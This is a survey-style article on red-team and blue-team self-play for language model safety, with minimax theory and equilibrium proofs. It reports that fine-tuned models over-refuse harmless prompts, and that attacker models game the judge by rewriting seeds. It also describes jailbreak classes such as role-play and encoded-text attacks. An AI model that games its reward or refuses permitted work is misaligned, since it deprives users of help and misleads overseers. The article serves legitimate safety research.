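# Red-Team and Blue-Team Self-Play as a Game-Theoretic Approach to Language Model Safety

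## Red-teaming, safety training and the game theory they draw on

Red-team and blue-team self-play is a method of training language models to withstand misuse. An attacker model (the red team) learns to write inputs that make a defender model (the blue team) fail, while the defender learns to answer those inputs safely and usefully. A judge, which can be a classifier, a reward model or an ordinary program, scores each exchange, and the scores determine what each side gains or loses. Researchers describe the two models as players in a game, mostly because game theory describes where such training should end up and how good the resulting defender would be. The method combines red-teaming, an old testing practice, with the standard ways of training a chat model to refuse harmful requests. Much of its mathematics goes back to a theorem that John von Neumann published in 1928.

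### Red-teaming

The US military began red-teaming in Cold War simulations in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). *STAR* (2024) adopts a definition of AI red-teaming from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a structured process of probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. Red-teaming differs from ordinary use because the tester wants the system to misbehave.

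Testers of language models usually look for one of two failures. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer forbids. A prompt injection is text, often in a web page or an email that the model reads during a task, that makes it follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. The common measure of both is the attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the defender fails.

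People, programs, or both together can do red-teaming. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) says that human testers contribute variety and automated ones volume, but that automated attackers have tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that do not work. It also notes that a red-team exercise, whether human or automated, measures risk at one moment, and the model changes afterwards.

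### How a chat model learns to refuse

A model that has only learned to continue text from the internet will often help with a harmful request, because its training data hold plenty of unsafe material. Developers usually correct this in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, they show the model prompts together with the replies they want and adjust its parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

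Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the desired reply, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token (a word or a piece of one), and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Lowering $\mathcal{L}$ makes the desired replies more probable. For safety, developers add harmful prompts to the ordinary ones, and pair the harmful ones with refusals.

Safety training can work with relatively few harmful prompts. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small open models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with safe replies written by GPT-4o. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B rejected over 90% of harmful prompts, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B rejected about 75%. Fine-tuning also caused over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests. Rejection rates passed 20% on prompts that only sound dangerous,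 such as asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the way training on one prompt affects others. A step that raises the probability of refusing one prompt also raises it for other prompts, roughly in proportion to how similar the network's gradients are on them. By that measure, harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous stayed similar throughout fine-tuning.

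The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model now writes its own replies, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the reward model has learned from people's choices between pairs of replies, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI runs the two stages. For the supervised one, a reasoning model answers safety-related prompts with the written policy included in its input, and a judge model filters out the unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the same reasoning and the same answer without the policy text. In the reinforcement stage OpenAI used to reward a model according to whether it had refused correctly, and it trained its reasoning model o3 in this way. For GPT-5 it changed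 the reward to

$$r = h \times s,$$

where $s$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reply keeps to the policy and $h$, also between 0 and 1, how much it helps the user. A reply that plainly breaks the policy earns nothing, however useful it is. A bare refusal earns little, because $h$ is low, so where a full answer would break the policy the model does best by explaining what it cannot give and offering a safe alternative.

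The change matters for red-teaming because a model that has learned when to refuse is classifying the request, and people can reword requests. Yuan and colleagues show that o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnic material when the wording was neutral, but refused the same question when the wording hinted at a bad purpose. One pair of prompts is little evidence by itself, but they also trained two versions of a model that differed only in the safety method. The version with the new reward was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and the two were about equally safe on openly malicious ones. The older training objective therefore left models more vulnerable to disguised requests, a weakness a red team could expect to find.

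### The attack-then-patch loop

Systematic red-teaming of chat models, by people and by machines, dates largely from 2022. In February, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, prompted one language model to write 500,000 questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and a classifier marked 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive. When they trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, the figure rose above 40%, but 78% of the attacker's questions contained the same word. This was an early case of mode collapse, in which an attacker narrows to a few attack types. They suggested that the attacker and target could be trained jointly. In September, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, reported on 324 crowdworkers who made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. At each turn the worker picked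 the more harmful of two replies. A preference model learned from the choices made with one version of the assistant, and its scores then served as the reward for RLHF. The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, though they still produced harmful replies.

Ganguli and colleagues had in effect completed one round of what became the usual loop. A red team attacks a fixed model, the developer retrains it on the attacks that worked and replaces the old version, and the next red team attacks the new one. Companies have often worked this way. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards, it produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. According to OpenAI, some led to product fixes and others to further training of the classifiers that monitor its models.

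The loop can also run with little human labour. In *ReSI* (2026), a pool of automated methods attacks the current model. An automated research process then tries different ways of building training data from the successful attacks, as well as different data mixtures and training settings. A candidate model can replace the current one only if it is safer, still follows instructions and does not refuse too much. The passing candidate with the largest safety gain becomes the target of the next round. The process stops when no candidate passes or after a preset number of rounds.

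The loop has a structural fault, however fast it runs. Retraining prepares the model for attacks that succeeded against its predecessor, but attackers can examine the new model before they attack it. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) call this the "adaptive gap", meaning that a defence tuned at one step stays exposed to the attacks of the next. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026) describes the same problem with fixed sets of refusal data, which fall behind as jailbreak strategies adapt to the defences in use. In informal tests, Ganguli and colleagues could get harmful output from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, a class of attack missing from their released dataset.

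Training against a fixed target also makes the attacker less useful. An attacker rewarded for beating one unchanging model can do well by exploiting a single weakness repeatedly, and the repeated word in the 2022 experiment seems to be an example. The developer then patches that weakness but may not learn about any others. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems, with attackers overfitting to obsolete exploits and defenders lagging behind new ones. Perez and colleagues had already pointed out a further imbalance, which is that an outside attacker needs only one success while the defender has to withstand every attack.

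Patching is still useful. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained an attacker against Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, retrained the model on the attacks that worked, and then tested it with five attack methods that were not used in training. A score for how specific and convincing the harmful replies were fell by 43.2% on average, so the training also helped against unfamiliar attacks. The gain was smaller, 20 to 28%, against the method that rewrites its attack in response to the model's refusals. Hand-written role-play templates still succeeded 27.8% of the time. These results cover only one small model, but a defence fitted to past attacks would be expected to work less well against an adaptive attacker. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) argues that human red teams are too slow and produce too few examples for training. If that is right, more effort from them will not close the gap. OpenAI has since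 turned to training attacker and defenders together.

A developer wants a defender that withstands whatever attack someone chooses after seeing it. Game theory provides an exact formulation of this goal.

### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

A strategy is a complete rule for how a player will act. Suppose a defender can deploy one of a few finished models and an attacker can use one of a few classes of attack. Each option is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over the pure ones. For example, the defender might choose a model at random for each conversation, with a 70% chance of using one and a 30% chance of using another. The payoff for each pair of choices is the attack success rate, which the attacker wants high and the defender wants low. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is always the other's equal loss.

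A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

Write $A$ for the table of attack success rates, with a row for each defence and a column for each attack. If the defender mixes the rows with probabilities $x$ and the attacker mixes the columns with probabilities $y$, the expected success rate is $x^{\top}Ay$. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then states that

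$$\min_{x}\max_{y}\; x^{\top}Ay \;=\; \max_{y}\min_{x}\; x^{\top}Ay \;=\; v.$$

On the left, the defender commits to a mixed strategy first and the attacker picks the best reply to it. In the middle, the attacker commits first. Committing first can never help a side, but by the theorem the order makes no difference when both sides can use mixed strategies. The common number $v$ is the value of the game. The defender has a mixed strategy that keeps the attacker's payoff to at most $v$, whatever the attacker does, and the attacker has one that secures at least $v$ against any defence. Together, two such strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium of the game gives the same value.

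People who apply the minimax theorem to language models do not always meet its conditions. It holds for two players with exactly opposed payoffs, each with finitely many pure strategies, provided that both can mix their strategies and care only about the expected payoff. With infinitely many strategies, a game may have no value, though Glicksberg later proved that one exists if the strategy sets are compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the payoff varies continuously. Capping the length of prompts and replies keeps a game between language models finite, but there are still far too many possible texts for anyone to write down the payoff table. The theorem proves only that an optimal mix exists, though one is easy to find when the table is small.

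### A game with two defences and two attacks

In a hypothetical example, a developer has two finished models. Defence R was trained mostly against role-play attacks, and defence E mostly against attacks in encoded text. The attacker can use either type of attack. The table gives an invented attack success rate for each pairing.

| | Role-play attack | Encoded-text attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence R** | 10% | 60% |
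| **Defence E** | 50% | 20% |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the best responses form a cycle. If the defender plays R, the attacker does best with encoded text, which has a 60% success rate. The defender's best response is E, which lowers that rate to 20%. The attacker should then switch to role-play, which succeeds 50% of the time against E, and the defender should return to R. A developer who keeps patching against the latest attack may likewise cycle through the same defenses.

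The order of commitment also matters as long as both sides stick to pure strategies. A defender who has to choose first takes E and suffers 50% at worst. An attacker who has to choose first takes encoded text and is sure of only 20%. Mixing closes the distance between these two figures. Let the defender deploy R with probability $p$ and E with probability $1-p$. The attack success rates, in per cent, are then

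$$\text{role-play: } 10p + 50(1-p) = 50 - 40p,$$

$$\text{encoded text: } 60p + 20(1-p) = 20 + 40p.$$

The attacker will use whichever attack has the higher success rate. As $p$ grows, the first attack's success rate falls and the second's rises, so the higher of the two is lowest when they are equal. Setting $50 - 40p = 20 + 40p$ gives $p = 30/80 = 0.375$, so the defender should deploy R in 37.5% of conversations and E in 62.5%. Both attacks then succeed 35% of the time.

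Let $q$ be the probability that the attacker uses role-play. The success rate is $10q + 60(1-q) = 60 - 50q$ against R and $50q + 20(1-q) = 20 + 30q$ against E. The defender will pick the defence with the lower rate, so the attacker maximises that lower rate by setting the two equal, at $q = 40/80 = 0.5$. If the attacker uses each attack half the time, the success rate is again 35% against either defence. The two calculations agree, as they must by the theorem, and the value of the game is 35% attack success.

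A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does against a best-responding opponent than the value of the game. For a defender's mix $x$, it is $\max_y x^{\top}Ay - v$. If the defender always uses defence R, an attacker who knows this succeeds 60% of the time, so the exploitability is $60 - 35 = 25$ percentage points. For defence E, the attacker succeeds 50% of the time and the exploitability is 15 points. The optimal mix has an exploitability of zero, which means that no other way of choosing between these two models has a better worst case, but 35% of attacks still get through.

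An ordinary benchmark would not show this difference. On a test set split evenly between role-play and encoded-text attacks, the success rate is 35% against R, E and every mix of them. A benchmark of old attacks can even show an improvement when the worst case has become worse. Suppose the developer starts with E, sees role-play attacks succeed half the time, and patches the model until it behaves like R. The success rate of role-play attacks drops from 50% to 10%, but the worst case against an attacker who adapts rises from 50% to 60%.

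Some papers use the word exploitability for a property of the pair. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Game*, add up what every player could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay put:

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\sigma) = \sum_i \Big(\max_{\pi_i'} U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the joint strategy, $U_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $\pi_i$ its current strategy and $\pi_{-i}$ the strategies of the rest. Take defence R against encoded text. The attacker is already at a best response and could gain nothing, and the defender could gain 40 points by moving to E, so the sum is 40. The one-sided definition splits this total into 25 points for the defender's choice of R and 15 for the attacker's choice of encoded text, which by itself guarantees 20% where 35% was available. The sum reaches zero only at an equilibrium. While it is above zero,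 it does not show which side is the weak one, and for safety the defender's part is the one that counts.

The defender in the example chooses randomly between models R and E before the attack arrives, but a real chat model reads the prompt before it replies. If a single model could recognise both classes of attack without error, and treat role-play as R does and encoded text as E does, the attacker's best option would be encoded text, with a success rate of 20%. The lowest rate the defender can guarantee by mixing models without seeing the prompt is 35%.

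## Players, moves and rewards in the red-team game

Liu and colleagues designed a game based on a single exchange of prompt and reply, and a training method, Self-RedTeam, that uses the game. Their paper first appeared in June 2025, and a revised version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Their game is a convenient standard formulation because it is simple and other work on language models uses close variants of it.

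The attacker's strategy $\pi_A$ is a probability distribution over prompts. The defender's strategy $\pi_D$ gives a probability distribution over replies for every prompt. In each round the attacker draws a prompt $y_A$, the defender reads it and draws a reply $y_D$, and the judge gives the pair a score $r(y_A, y_D)$ between $-1$ and $1$. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one, so the objective is

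$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the prompts and replies that the two strategies produce.

An unsafe reply scores $-1$, a bare refusal scores 0, and a safe reply that also helps scores above 0. Liu and colleagues use this version of the game to prove that the defender answers every prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium. For training, they use a more detailed reward and give the attacker less freedom.

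### One round, step by step

In training, the attacker rewrites a seed, which is a plain request from a fixed dataset. For their first experiments, Liu and colleagues took 26,000 seeds from WildJailbreak, an open dataset for safety training. Half were harmful requests, and half were harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in form. For example, the harmless counterpart of a request for a program that deletes government files is a request for one that reads public files.

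The attacker rewrites half of the seeds of each kind, and the other half go to the defender unchanged. The defender therefore sees four kinds of prompt in equal shares: plain harmful, rewritten harmful, plain harmless and rewritten harmless.

The attacker has to disguise the request while keeping its intent if the seed is harmful, or write a prompt that only looks like an attack if the seed is harmless. It first reasons in a hidden part of its output, then writes the prompt. The defender sees only the prompt and also reasons privately before replying.

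The judge then receives the prompt and the reply but neither side's reasoning. It gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. In the first experiments the judge was WildGuard, an open classifier with 7 billion parameters. It labels the attacker's rewritten prompt, which can therefore get a different label from its seed.

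### What each outcome is worth

The game's payoff has two terms:

$$R_{D,\text{game}} = \pm\, r_{\text{harm}} \;\pm\; r_{\text{refusal}}, \qquad R_{A,\text{game}} = -R_{D,\text{game}}.$$

For the defender, $r_{\text{harm}}$ is positive if the reply is harmless and negative if it is harmful. $r_{\text{refusal}}$ is positive if the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and negative if it refuses a harmless prompt or answers a harmful one. Liu and colleagues give no numerical values for the two weights, so the table sets both to 1 for illustration.

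| Judge's label for the prompt | Defender's reply | Harm term | Refusal term | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | **+2** | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without refusal | +1 | −1 | **0** | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | **−2** | +2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +1 | +1 | **+2** | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | **0** | 0 |
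| Harmless | Harmful answer | −1 | +1 | **0** | 0 |

Three yes-or-no labels allow eight combinations. The table omits the two in which the judge marks a reply as both a refusal and harmful, which should be rare.

Without harmless seeds, the defender could earn +2 every time by refusing everything, the same reward as a model that had learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If half the prompts are harmless, refusing everything earns an average of 1, complying with everything averages 0, and judging every prompt correctly earns 2.

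If every harmless request were plain, the defender could still learn to refuse whatever resembles an attack, so the attacker also rewrites harmless seeds. On those prompts, the attacker earns 0 when the defender refuses and −2 when the defender answers safely, so training pushes it towards harmless prompts that provoke refusals. The defender therefore trains on the kind of request that made the fine-tuned models of Lu and colleagues over-refuse.

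On harmful prompts, a flat refusal earns the highest payoff. A reply that withholds the dangerous part and offers safe help earns 0 if the judge does not count it as a refusal. OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 ranks the second reply higher, as would the simple version of the game, in which a refusal scores 0 and a safe, helpful reply scores more. The refusal term favors nuanced replies over blanket refusals only on harmless prompts, though Liu and colleagues describe it as an incentive for such replies.

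The zeros in the table depend on the weights being equal. If $r_{\text{harm}}$ is larger than $r_{\text{refusal}}$, a safe answer to a harmful prompt and an unnecessary refusal both have positive payoffs, while a harmful answer to a prompt labelled harmless has a negative one. If $r_{\text{harm}}$ is smaller, all three signs flip. For any given prompt and refusal label, the defender still gains $2r_{\text{harm}}$ by making the reply harmless, so the incentive to be safe remains under any positive weights. But the weights determine whether every unsafe reply has a negative payoff, as it does in the simple version. Harmful answers to prompts labelled harmless are plausible, since the judge and the defender may both miss a well-disguised harmful request.

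### Rewards outside the zero-sum payoff

Because the judge labels the rewritten prompt, the attacker can increase its reward by departing from the seed. If the defender refuses everything suspicious, the attacker gets −2 for a harmful prompt. But if the attacker rewrites the harmful seed as a suspicious-looking prompt that the judge labels harmless, the refusal counts as a mistake and the attacker gets 0. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues add $r_{\text{revision}}$ to the attacker's reward when the prompt's label matches the seed's and subtract it when it does not. This term is not always strong enough. When they trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender, the share of faithful rewrites fell to about half, apparently because unfaithful ones won more often.

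Each side also earns $+r_{\text{format}}$ for separating its reasoning from its answer correctly and $-r_{\text{format}}$ for failing to. If we add up everything the two sides receive, the game terms cancel and the others remain:

$$R_A + R_D = R_{A,\text{format}} + R_{D,\text{format}} + R_{A,\text{revision}}.$$

In an exactly zero-sum game, the two players' rewards would always sum to zero. The format terms have little effect on the game, because they become constants once both sides reliably follow the template.

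The revision term depends only on the attacker's prompt, which the defender cannot change. We could therefore subtract it from the defender's reward, making the game zero-sum again, without changing the defender's best reply to any prompt. With the format terms constant, the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game in which the attacker is penalized for departing from its seed. This penalty limits what the training covers, because the attacker may avoid a prompt that would beat the defender if the judge would label that prompt differently from its seed. An attacker outside the laboratory has no seed and faces no such penalty.

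### The training loop

One model plays both roles in Self-RedTeam, under different instructions. At the start of each training step the program freezes the model's current weights. The frozen model plays a batch of rounds, first as attacker and then as defender, and the judge scores them. Every token the model wrote in role $P$ then receives an advantage, a number that says how strongly to encourage it:

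$$\mathcal{A}_{P,t} = R_P - \beta\sum_{i=t}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(i).$$

$R_P$ is the total reward for that role in that round. $\mathrm{KL}(i)$ measures how far the model's probabilities at token $i$ have moved from those of a reference model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this drift is penalized. The penalty is meant to keep the model from producing strange text that earns a high reward. It applies to each role separately, so it is also outside the zero-sum payoff.

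Next the program standardises the advantages separately for each role, subtracting the role's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Liu and colleagues found this separation particularly important for good performance. A likely reason is that one side often wins most rounds. If that side is the attacker, pooling the roles would make nearly every attack look good and nearly every reply look bad, regardless of quality. Standardising by role avoids this by comparing each output only with others from the same role.

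The update then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho\,\mathcal{A}^{\text{norm}},\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\mathcal{A}^{\text{norm}}\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho$ is a token's probability under the updated weights divided by its probability under the frozen ones, and $\mathcal{A}^{\text{norm}}$ is the standardised advantage. The loss falls when tokens with positive advantage become more probable and tokens with negative advantage less so. The clipping removes the benefit of pushing $\rho$ further once it has moved by more than $\epsilon$ in the rewarded direction, which discourages large changes from a single batch. After a few such updates, the program freezes the new weights and the next batch begins. Both roles have changed by then, so neither trains for long against an outdated opponent.

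Generating new attacks lengthens training. Rewriting half the seeds increases the number of training samples by 50%, and a full run on Llama-3.1-8B took 2 hours 43 minutes, compared with 1 hour 51 minutes for training the defender alone on a fixed set of prompts.

None of these rewards measures how good an answer is, so a curt, harmless answer to a harmless prompt earns the full +2. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a variant that adds supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's own replies to harmless requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, self-play alone lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark for following ordinary instructions, from 33.4% to 20.7%, and adding the fine-tuning brought it back to 34.9%. The missing quality term cannot fully explain the drop, because self-play without the hidden reasoning still scored 31.7% under the same rewards.

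### Who moves first

The defender moves second in each round. *MAGIC* (2026) formalises this exchange as a sequential game and uses the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is stricter than the ordinary Nash equilibrium. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender's reply must be a best response to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker would never send. An ordinary Nash equilibrium allows the defender to answer unsent prompts badly, for instance by refusing harmless ones, as long as the attacker would not gain by switching to them.

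Moving second is worth a lot to a defender that can use the information. In the two-by-two example, recognising the attack cut the worst case from 35% to 20%. A defender with unlimited capacity could adapt in this way to every prompt there is. It would choose the highest-scoring reply to each one separately, and the attacker could do no better than to find the prompt whose best reply scores lowest:

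$$\min_{y_A}\max_{y_D}\; r(y_A,y_D).$$

A defender that could learn its answer to each prompt separately would not need to randomise or to train against a clever attacker. It would eventually learn just as much from an attacker that simply sent every possible prompt now and then. Real defenders have a limited number of parameters and see a tiny share of possible prompts, and changing how they answer one prompt affects their answers to others. The main difficulty is therefore generalising to prompts they have not seen, and the attacker helps by choosing the prompts they train on.

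*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models jailbreaking as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds after seeing it. The defender is the leader because, in a longer conversation, its reply comes before the attacker's next prompt. A partial answer that steers the attacker towards something safer avoids an immediate failure, but it prolongs the conversation and can give the attacker material for a better follow-up. The defender should therefore judge a reply by what the attacker is likely to do with it. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, so its reward cannot account for how a reply affects later prompts, though Liu and colleagues say the framework extends easily to several turns.

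Which side fixes its whole strategy first also matters. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), once the order of moves is explicit, the problem is closer to Stackelberg optimisation than to simultaneous self-play, because the first player can commit to a strategy that changes how the second responds. During self-play both sides keep changing, so neither is committed to a strategy. At release the developer commits to fixed weights, and attackers can then probe the model for as long as they like before choosing a prompt.

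Let $V(\pi_A,\theta)$ be the defender's expected payoff when the attacker plays $\pi_A$ and the defender has weights $\theta$. Then

$$\max_{\theta}\min_{\pi_A} V(\pi_A,\theta)\;\le\;\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\theta} V(\pi_A,\theta).$$

The left side describes release, where the developer commits and the attacker adapts. The right side follows the order in Liu and colleagues' objective, where the attacker commits and the defender adapts. When the two sides differ, the right side makes the defender look safer than it will be in use. The difference can be large. Suppose the developer in the two-by-two example must use a single model that cannot adapt to the prompt. An attacker that commits first can use each attack half the time and succeed 35% of the time against either model, but if the developer commits first, the attacker succeeds at least 50% of the time.

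The two orders have the same value if the game has a Nash equilibrium among the strategies that the players can use. This holds if the defender is unlimited, because it already has a best reply to every prompt and gains nothing from knowing the attacker's strategy in advance. It also holds if the defender randomises over a finite set of models, prompts have a maximum length, and the attacker cannot tell which model will answer. In that case the minimax theorem applies, and both orders give 35% in the example.

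A single network with limited capacity has neither guarantee. Averaging the weights of defences R and E would not normally produce a model that behaves like R in some conversations and like E in others. The network samples its words at random, but this reproduces the mixture only if it can learn both behaviours. A gap between the two orders can therefore remain even when results against the attacker from training are good.

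Even the 35% chance of success holds only for a single attempt. If the system picks a model separately for each conversation and the attacker can keep starting new conversations, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is $1-0.65^5$, or about 88%.

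## What a Nash equilibrium guarantees about safety

Liu and colleagues base the safety claim for Self-RedTeam on a proof that if the attacker and defender are at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every prompt scores at least 0. In the simple version of their game, this means that every reply is safe, even to prompts the attacker never sends. They state in an appendix that the proof does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

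### The proof

Let $V(\pi_A,\pi_D)$ be the average score when the attacker plays $\pi_A$ and the defender plays $\pi_D$, and let $(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)$ be a Nash equilibrium.

The defender always has the option of refusing everything. A refusal scores 0 on every prompt, so this strategy averages 0 against any attacker. At an equilibrium the defender cannot gain by switching to it, so

$$V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\;\ge\;0.$$

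The attacker could pick any single prompt $y$ and send it every time. At an equilibrium this switch cannot lower the score, so for every $y$

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_D\sim\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid y)}\big[r(y,y_D)\big]\;\ge\;V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\;\ge\;0.$$

Every prompt therefore has an average score of at least 0.

Liu and colleagues argue by contradiction. They suppose that the defender's reply to some prompt is unsafe and scores −1. An attacker that always sent this prompt would give the defender a score of −1, so the equilibrium score could be no higher than −1. But the defender could then raise its score to 0 by refusing everything, so the pair was not at an equilibrium. This version of the argument assumes that the defender has one fixed reply to each prompt, whereas language models usually sample their replies at random.

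The proof requires only that the network can learn to refuse everything and that an equilibrium exists among the strategies available to the two sides. The defender does not need unlimited capacity, but there may be no such equilibrium for a single network of limited capacity.

### The assumptions behind the proof

The theorem's guarantee covers only prompts that the attacker can send. Liu and colleagues interpret the training rules on format and seeds as constraints on the attacker's strategies, so the guarantee holds only against attackers that follow those rules.

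The constraints also block a step in the proof, in which the attacker switches to sending the same harmful prompt every time. An attacker that has to turn harmless seeds into harmless prompts cannot do this. The conclusion still holds for a defender with unlimited capacity. For each seed, the attacker sends the worst-scoring prompt that the constraints allow. The defender gives that prompt its best reply, which scores at least 0, so every other prompt allowed for that seed scores at least 0. In practice, training enforces the constraints only through penalties in the reward. Liu and colleagues cite a standard result that large enough penalties keep the error within a bound, but they do not calculate the bound for their training.

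"Safe" also means safe according to the judge. Suppose the judge mistakes a harmful reply for a safe and helpful one and scores it 0.3. That reply scores higher than a refusal, so a defender playing its best response may well choose it. Self-play rewards the attacker for finding the defender's errors, but the attacker loses 0.3 whenever the judge makes this mistake, so it has no reason to expose it.

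Liu and colleagues have evidence that their results are not an artefact of one judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3Guard as the judge instead of WildGuard. When scored by WildGuard, this model did better on 8 of 11 measures than the model trained with WildGuard. Attack success also fell when measured by judges not used in training. The average improvement is therefore probably real, but the theorem concerns the worst prompt, and a judge that is right about nearly every test prompt can still be wrong about the one an attacker chooses.

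The proof uses the score of a refusal as a lower bound, which works as long as a refusal scores at least 0 on every prompt. Liu and colleagues say that most reward models used in RLHF are consistent with this condition, since they grade both harm and helpfulness. But the payoff Liu and colleagues use in training violates it if the refusal weight exceeds the harm weight, because refusing a harmless prompt then scores below 0.

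With equal weights the floor is 0, but a score of 0 no longer means the reply is safe, because a harmful answer to a prompt labelled harmless also scores 0 in the payoff table. A defender could give harmful answers to well-disguised requests and still meet the requirement of averaging at least 0 on every prompt. The argument from refusal applies to the training game only if the harm weight is larger.

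Another argument works for any positive weights. The best reply is to refuse a harmful prompt or safely answer a harmless one, and either earns $r_{\text{harm}}+r_{\text{refusal}}$. A defender that could always find this reply would earn the maximum against every attacker. The equilibrium score would then also be the maximum, and no prompt could have a lower average score, so every reply would have to be correct by the judge's labels. But this assumes that the defender can predict how the judge will label every prompt. A real network can't do that, and refusing is the only strategy it can rely on.

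### Averages can hide failures

Even in the simple game, the theorem only bounds the average score of the replies to each prompt. Suppose the defender answers the same prompt ten times. Nine answers are safe and helpful and score 0.3 each, and one is unsafe and scores −1. The average is

$$\frac{9\times 0.3-1}{10}=0.17,$$

which is above 0, although one attempt in ten succeeds.

More generally, let $s$ be the highest score that a safe reply to a given prompt can earn, and let $p$ be the probability of an unsafe reply. The average is then at most $(1-p)s-p$. At an equilibrium with value $V$ the average must be at least $V$, so

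$$p\;\le\;\frac{s-V}{1+s}.$$

With $V=0$, up to 23% of replies could be unsafe if $s=0.3$, and up to half if $s=1$. If no safe reply can score above 0, $p$ must be 0. Safe replies to a plainly malicious request cannot score above 0 if the judge gives no credit for anything beyond a refusal. Failures can therefore occur only on prompts to which a safe reply would have been useful, such as requests with both legitimate and harmful uses.

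A defender that mixes good and bad replies to a prompt could do better by always giving the good one. If the attacker ever sends that prompt, the change would raise the defender's average score, so the mixture cannot be part of an equilibrium. The mixture can occur in equilibrium only on prompts the attacker never sends, and requiring the equilibrium to be subgame-perfect rules it out there too.

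*MAGIC* proves the corresponding result, assuming that every prompt has some safe fallback reply that scores at least 0. At a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every reply the defender might give then scores at least 0, because a best response uses only the highest-scoring replies, and the highest score cannot be lower than the fallback's. *MAGIC* describes Liu and colleagues' guarantee as holding only in expectation. That guarantee does average over the defender's random choice of reply, but it holds for each prompt separately. If the defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt, an ordinary Nash equilibrium is enough to rule out unsafe replies.

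*MAGIC*'s proof does not involve the attacker. In effect, it shows that if the best reply to every prompt is safe, a defender that always gives the best reply is safe. Training rewards the defender only for replies to prompts it receives, so it does not enforce best replies to other prompts. Its replies to those depend on how well it generalises. *MAGIC* also calls an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium generally intractable for large language models, and approximates one by training each side in turn while the other stays fixed.

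### Close to an equilibrium

Training can at best be expected to come close to an equilibrium. Suppose that the defender could gain at most $\varepsilon_D$ by switching strategy, and the attacker at most $\varepsilon_A$. The defender's half of the proof now gives $V\ge-\varepsilon_D$, and the attacker's half says that no prompt averages less than $V-\varepsilon_A$. Every prompt therefore averages at least

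$$-(\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_D).$$

The sum in brackets is the exploitability of the pair as Ma and colleagues define it. The bound on unsafe replies becomes

$$p\;\le\;\frac{s+\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_D}{1+s}.$$

For malicious prompts with $s=0$, the chance of an unsafe reply is at most the exploitability. If the exploitability is 0.05, an attempt with the worst such prompt can succeed up to 5% of the time, and an attacker who tries 20 times could have a 64% chance of at least one success. For prompts with $s=0.3$, the bound on a single attempt is 27%.

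The extra protection for prompts that the attacker does send also weakens. If the attacker sends a prompt 1% of the time, a reply that scores one point below the best one lowers the defender's average score by only 0.01. The defender can therefore give very bad replies to rare prompts even when $\varepsilon_D$ is small, so safety on those prompts depends mostly on $\varepsilon_A$.

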